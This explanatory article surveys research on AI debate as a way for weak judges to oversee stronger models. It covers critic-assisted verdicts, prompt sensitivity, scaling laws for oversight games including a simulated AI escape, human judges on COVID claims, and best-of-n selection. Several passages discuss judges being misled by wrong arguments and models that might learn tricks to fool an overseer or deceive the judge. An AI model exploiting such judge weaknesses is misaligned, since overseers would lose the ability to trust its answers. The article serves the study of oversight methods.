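To find out whether judges did their own checking, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of correct verdicts and answer a fixed set of questions about each. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of these verdicts. With a critic, the rate fell to between 16% and 31%. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. The judges in the three successful pairs did their own checking in 78% to 100% of verdicts, with or without a critic.

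In one case where the critic helped, the program had to build a tree with *n* points whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The prover's code rejected totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, because the whole tree has *n* points and each of the other *n* − 1 subtrees has at least one. Without a critic, the judge accepted the code after rerunning the sample inputs and a trivial case. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge rederived it, worked through a tree of three points with a requested total of 3, found that the minimum was 5, and rejected the code.

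In one failed case, the prover's program printed 4 for an input of zero, when the right answer was 1. The critic identified that input but misstated what the program would print. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table that wrongly listed a special rule for zero in the code, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

There is little evidence that checking matters separately from the critic's ability. In both unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge *and* the judge rarely checked. No pair combined a better critic with a judge that didn't check, which would distinguish the two explanations. The checking rates also come from a single model's labels, which no human reviewed, and one of the judges it rated at 98% to 100% was itself a version of Claude Opus.

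In the successful pairs, the judges scored within three points of the critics, so a judge that copied the critic would have done almost as well. Checking becomes valuable when the critic might be wrong on purpose, but these critics had no reason to deceive because prover and critic could both win. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the study, objected that this sounded like a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. The researchers agreed that their format was not adversarial and said they wanted to test competitive versions under optimisation. The results therefore support asking an honest second model for its opinion, but they don't measure how well a weak judge would resist a dishonest one.

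### Prompts, stronger judges and five data points

The 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pair depended partly on the judge's instructions. The original prompt instructed the judge to distrust the prover's defence and construct its own test. In some debates this led the judge to invent errors in correct programs. In one, it described a bug that a line of the code prevented, and overruled both the prover and the critic. Elasky and colleagues reran the verdicts with a simpler prompt and with the larger model as judge.

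| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| 35B, simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 (4.5 to 10.3) |
| 122B, original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 (0.8 to 5.8) |
| 122B, simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 (−0.5 to 4.4) |

Debate scores hardly moved, while consultancy scores rose with either change, so half of the original gain came from a prompt that lowered consultancy scores unnecessarily. The researchers treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pair. They did not rerun the puzzle pairs, so their gains of 14 and 16 points may also depend on the prompt. The same change made gpt-oss-20B worse in every format, partly through channel noise, as the share of its debate verdicts that a program could read fell from over 99% to 87%.

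Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain on programming problems. Adding a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own answer, did not significantly improve the larger Qwen pair's score and lowered the smaller pair's score by 5.6 points.

Five pairs are very few for identifying a cause. There are ten ways to choose three pairs out of five, so a property unrelated to debate would have a one in ten chance of ranking the three successful pairs highest. Those three pairs were also the most capable overall, and they included both puzzle pairs but only one of the three programming pairs. General ability or the type of task could therefore account for much of the split. The two null results also don't prove that debate had no effect, because their intervals allow gains of three to four points. Elasky and colleagues call the critic's advantage over the judge a hypothesis that fits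 their data, and recommend measuring that advantage on a small labelled sample before relying on debate.

Such a sample needs a sound answer key. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, the same team found a false acceptance rate of 90% with debate and 30% when the judge saw only the answer. They traced the difference to faults in the tasks, and an automated review later flagged 646 of the tasks for problems such as ambiguous instructions or broken tests. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) reports that models often reached correct final answers in mathematics through nonsensical steps, even on olympiad problems only a few months old. If only the final answer counts, a judge that rejects such an answer over a valid objection to a step is marked wrong.

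### One critique was enough for the verdict

Elasky and colleagues also ran a shorter debate, in which the judge saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict as in the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, and the macro-F1 scores did not differ significantly. Rebuttals had a larger effect on Qwen3-4B, the weakest judge, turning 104 of its rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, but they did not improve its score.

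Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant effect from cutting debates from three rounds to one. Since the prover's answer is the same in both formats, leaving out the rebuttals cuts the added cost per puzzle from $1.55 to $0.76 for the Opus pair and from $0.49 to $0.13 for the Gemini pair.

Rebuttals should matter most when a critic makes a false objection, since the prover can answer it. These critics rarely objected falsely to puzzle answers, so rebuttals had little to correct. If a critic tried to mislead the judge, the prover's reply might be essential.

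### Wider gaps in ability

A critic needs to know more than the judge, but the judge needs to follow the criticism. A wider gap in ability gives the critic more to point out but makes its criticism harder for the judge to follow. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated the overall effect of the gap in debate and three other games between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it.

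They measured ability with *Elo ratings*, a system from chess. If an overseer has rating *G* and its opponent has rating *H*, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

An overseer has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal and a 9% chance when it is rated 400 points lower. Each model received separate ratings for how well it played each side of a game. The researchers measured a model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then fitted lines relating general ability to skill in each game.

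In debate, the judges' skill rose with their general ability, but stronger debaters were about as good at misleading them as weaker ones. This suggests that stronger debaters need not make the judge's task harder, perhaps because the debater arguing for the truth also becomes stronger. The pattern appeared on three sets of questions but not on a fourth, and each set had only 20 questions.

Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability. They allowed a trusted model to oversee a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next, and chose the number of steps that gave the highest overall chance of success. The estimate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding hidden flaws in code, and 9.4% for a simulated escape by an AI system.

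Debate's apparent lead is misleading because a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. An estimate of 51.7% means the judge has learned almost nothing from the debate. The estimate is also an extrapolation, because the models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377.

### Judges who already have an opinion

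A verifier may also start with a view on the claim it is checking. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged specific factual claims about the disease before and after questioning either two opposing GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant defending a randomly assigned side. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements in 448 sessions of each kind.

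| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream views | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Debate improved both groups by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was significant for people with mainstream views but not for sceptics (*p* = 0.2). Consultancy did the most harm when a judge started with the correct answer and the consultant argued for the other side, with no opposing debater to defend the judge's answer. In 140 such sessions, only 49% of judges kept their correct answer.

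Model judges did about as well as people after a debate. GPT-4o scored 69.8%, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.7%, 19 points more than after consultancy. When GPT-4o judged as one of the participants, using that person's background and beliefs, it scored up to 78.5%. Only Qwen2.5-7B was weaker than the debaters. The debaters could also quote from reference sources, so part of the benefit may again have come from new information. The consultant had to defend a false position half the time, so the comparison is weak evidence about an adviser that is usually right.

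### Winning debates and being right

All the results so far concern verdicts. Better verdicts make it easier to catch a false answer, but they don't guarantee that training will make honesty the model's best policy, which is the goal *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) sets.

An inaccurate judge can still train a model well. Suppose it gives every right answer a 30% chance of being correct and every wrong one 10%. It would reject everything, yet a model that learned to produce the highest-scoring answers would become more accurate. Conversely, a judge that is usually accurate can lead to worse results if it overrates a few wrong answers. Suppose 40% of a prover's answers are right, 55% are wrong and score below every right answer, and 5% are wrong but score above every right answer. If the prover writes *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer is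 right with probability 0.95ⁿ − 0.55ⁿ. This is 40% for one answer and 72% for five, but only 36% for twenty, although the judge's score for the chosen answer keeps rising. If a critic exposed four-fifths of the high-scoring wrong answers, the figure for twenty would be 82%.

In its 2026 best-of-*n* experiments, the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for this effect in real models. It used 28 questions, most of which Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually got wrong. For each question, Sonnet wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer, and 20 rebuttals to each critique. After each exchange, a weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that the answer was correct. These estimates let the group calculate which answers would be selected under more or less pressure to win, and how many of those were right.

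With no critic, stronger selection made answers to the programming problems more convincing but less accurate. On the puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic largely reversed the loss of accuracy on the programming problems and also helped on formal proofs written in Lean. The test had too few questions to rule out a small benefit from also improving the critic.

Rebuttals mattered here, unlike in Elasky and colleagues' tests, possibly because Arcadia Alignment forbade its critics to concede, so a correct answer always faced an attack that needed a reply. Rebuttals raised the accuracy of the selected answers on programs and puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs. Debate also did better on programs and puzzles than giving the prover extra thinking time equal in length to the longest debate, but on Lean proofs the extra thinking helped more.

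One of the published critiques shows that a judge can reach the right verdict by accepting a false sub-claim. In the problem, a walker starts at the centre of a star with *N* arms of length *M* and moves to a random neighbouring point each time. The program must calculate the average number of moves needed to visit every point. The prover guessed a formula that fits the sample input but wrongly gives 6 for two arms of length 1. One critique also gave 6 and named no failing case, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. Another wrongly stated that the answer was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

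The true answer is 5. The first move reaches one end. Each further attempt takes two moves, back to the centre and out again, and succeeds half the time, so reaching the other end takes four more moves on average. The second critique correctly concluded that the formula was wrong, but the number that persuaded the judge was also wrong. Arcadia Alignment counts this critique as a successful counterexample. A judge that accepts a wrong calculation unchecked might also accept one against a correct program.

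Selecting among finished answers is only a stand-in for training. It treats each question separately, so it can't show whether a model would learn a trick that fools the judge across many questions. The judge also answered with a single word, although letting it reason first changed little on the programming problems. Elasky and colleagues did no training either, and caution that a model trained on better labels will not necessarily become more accurate or stay reliable.
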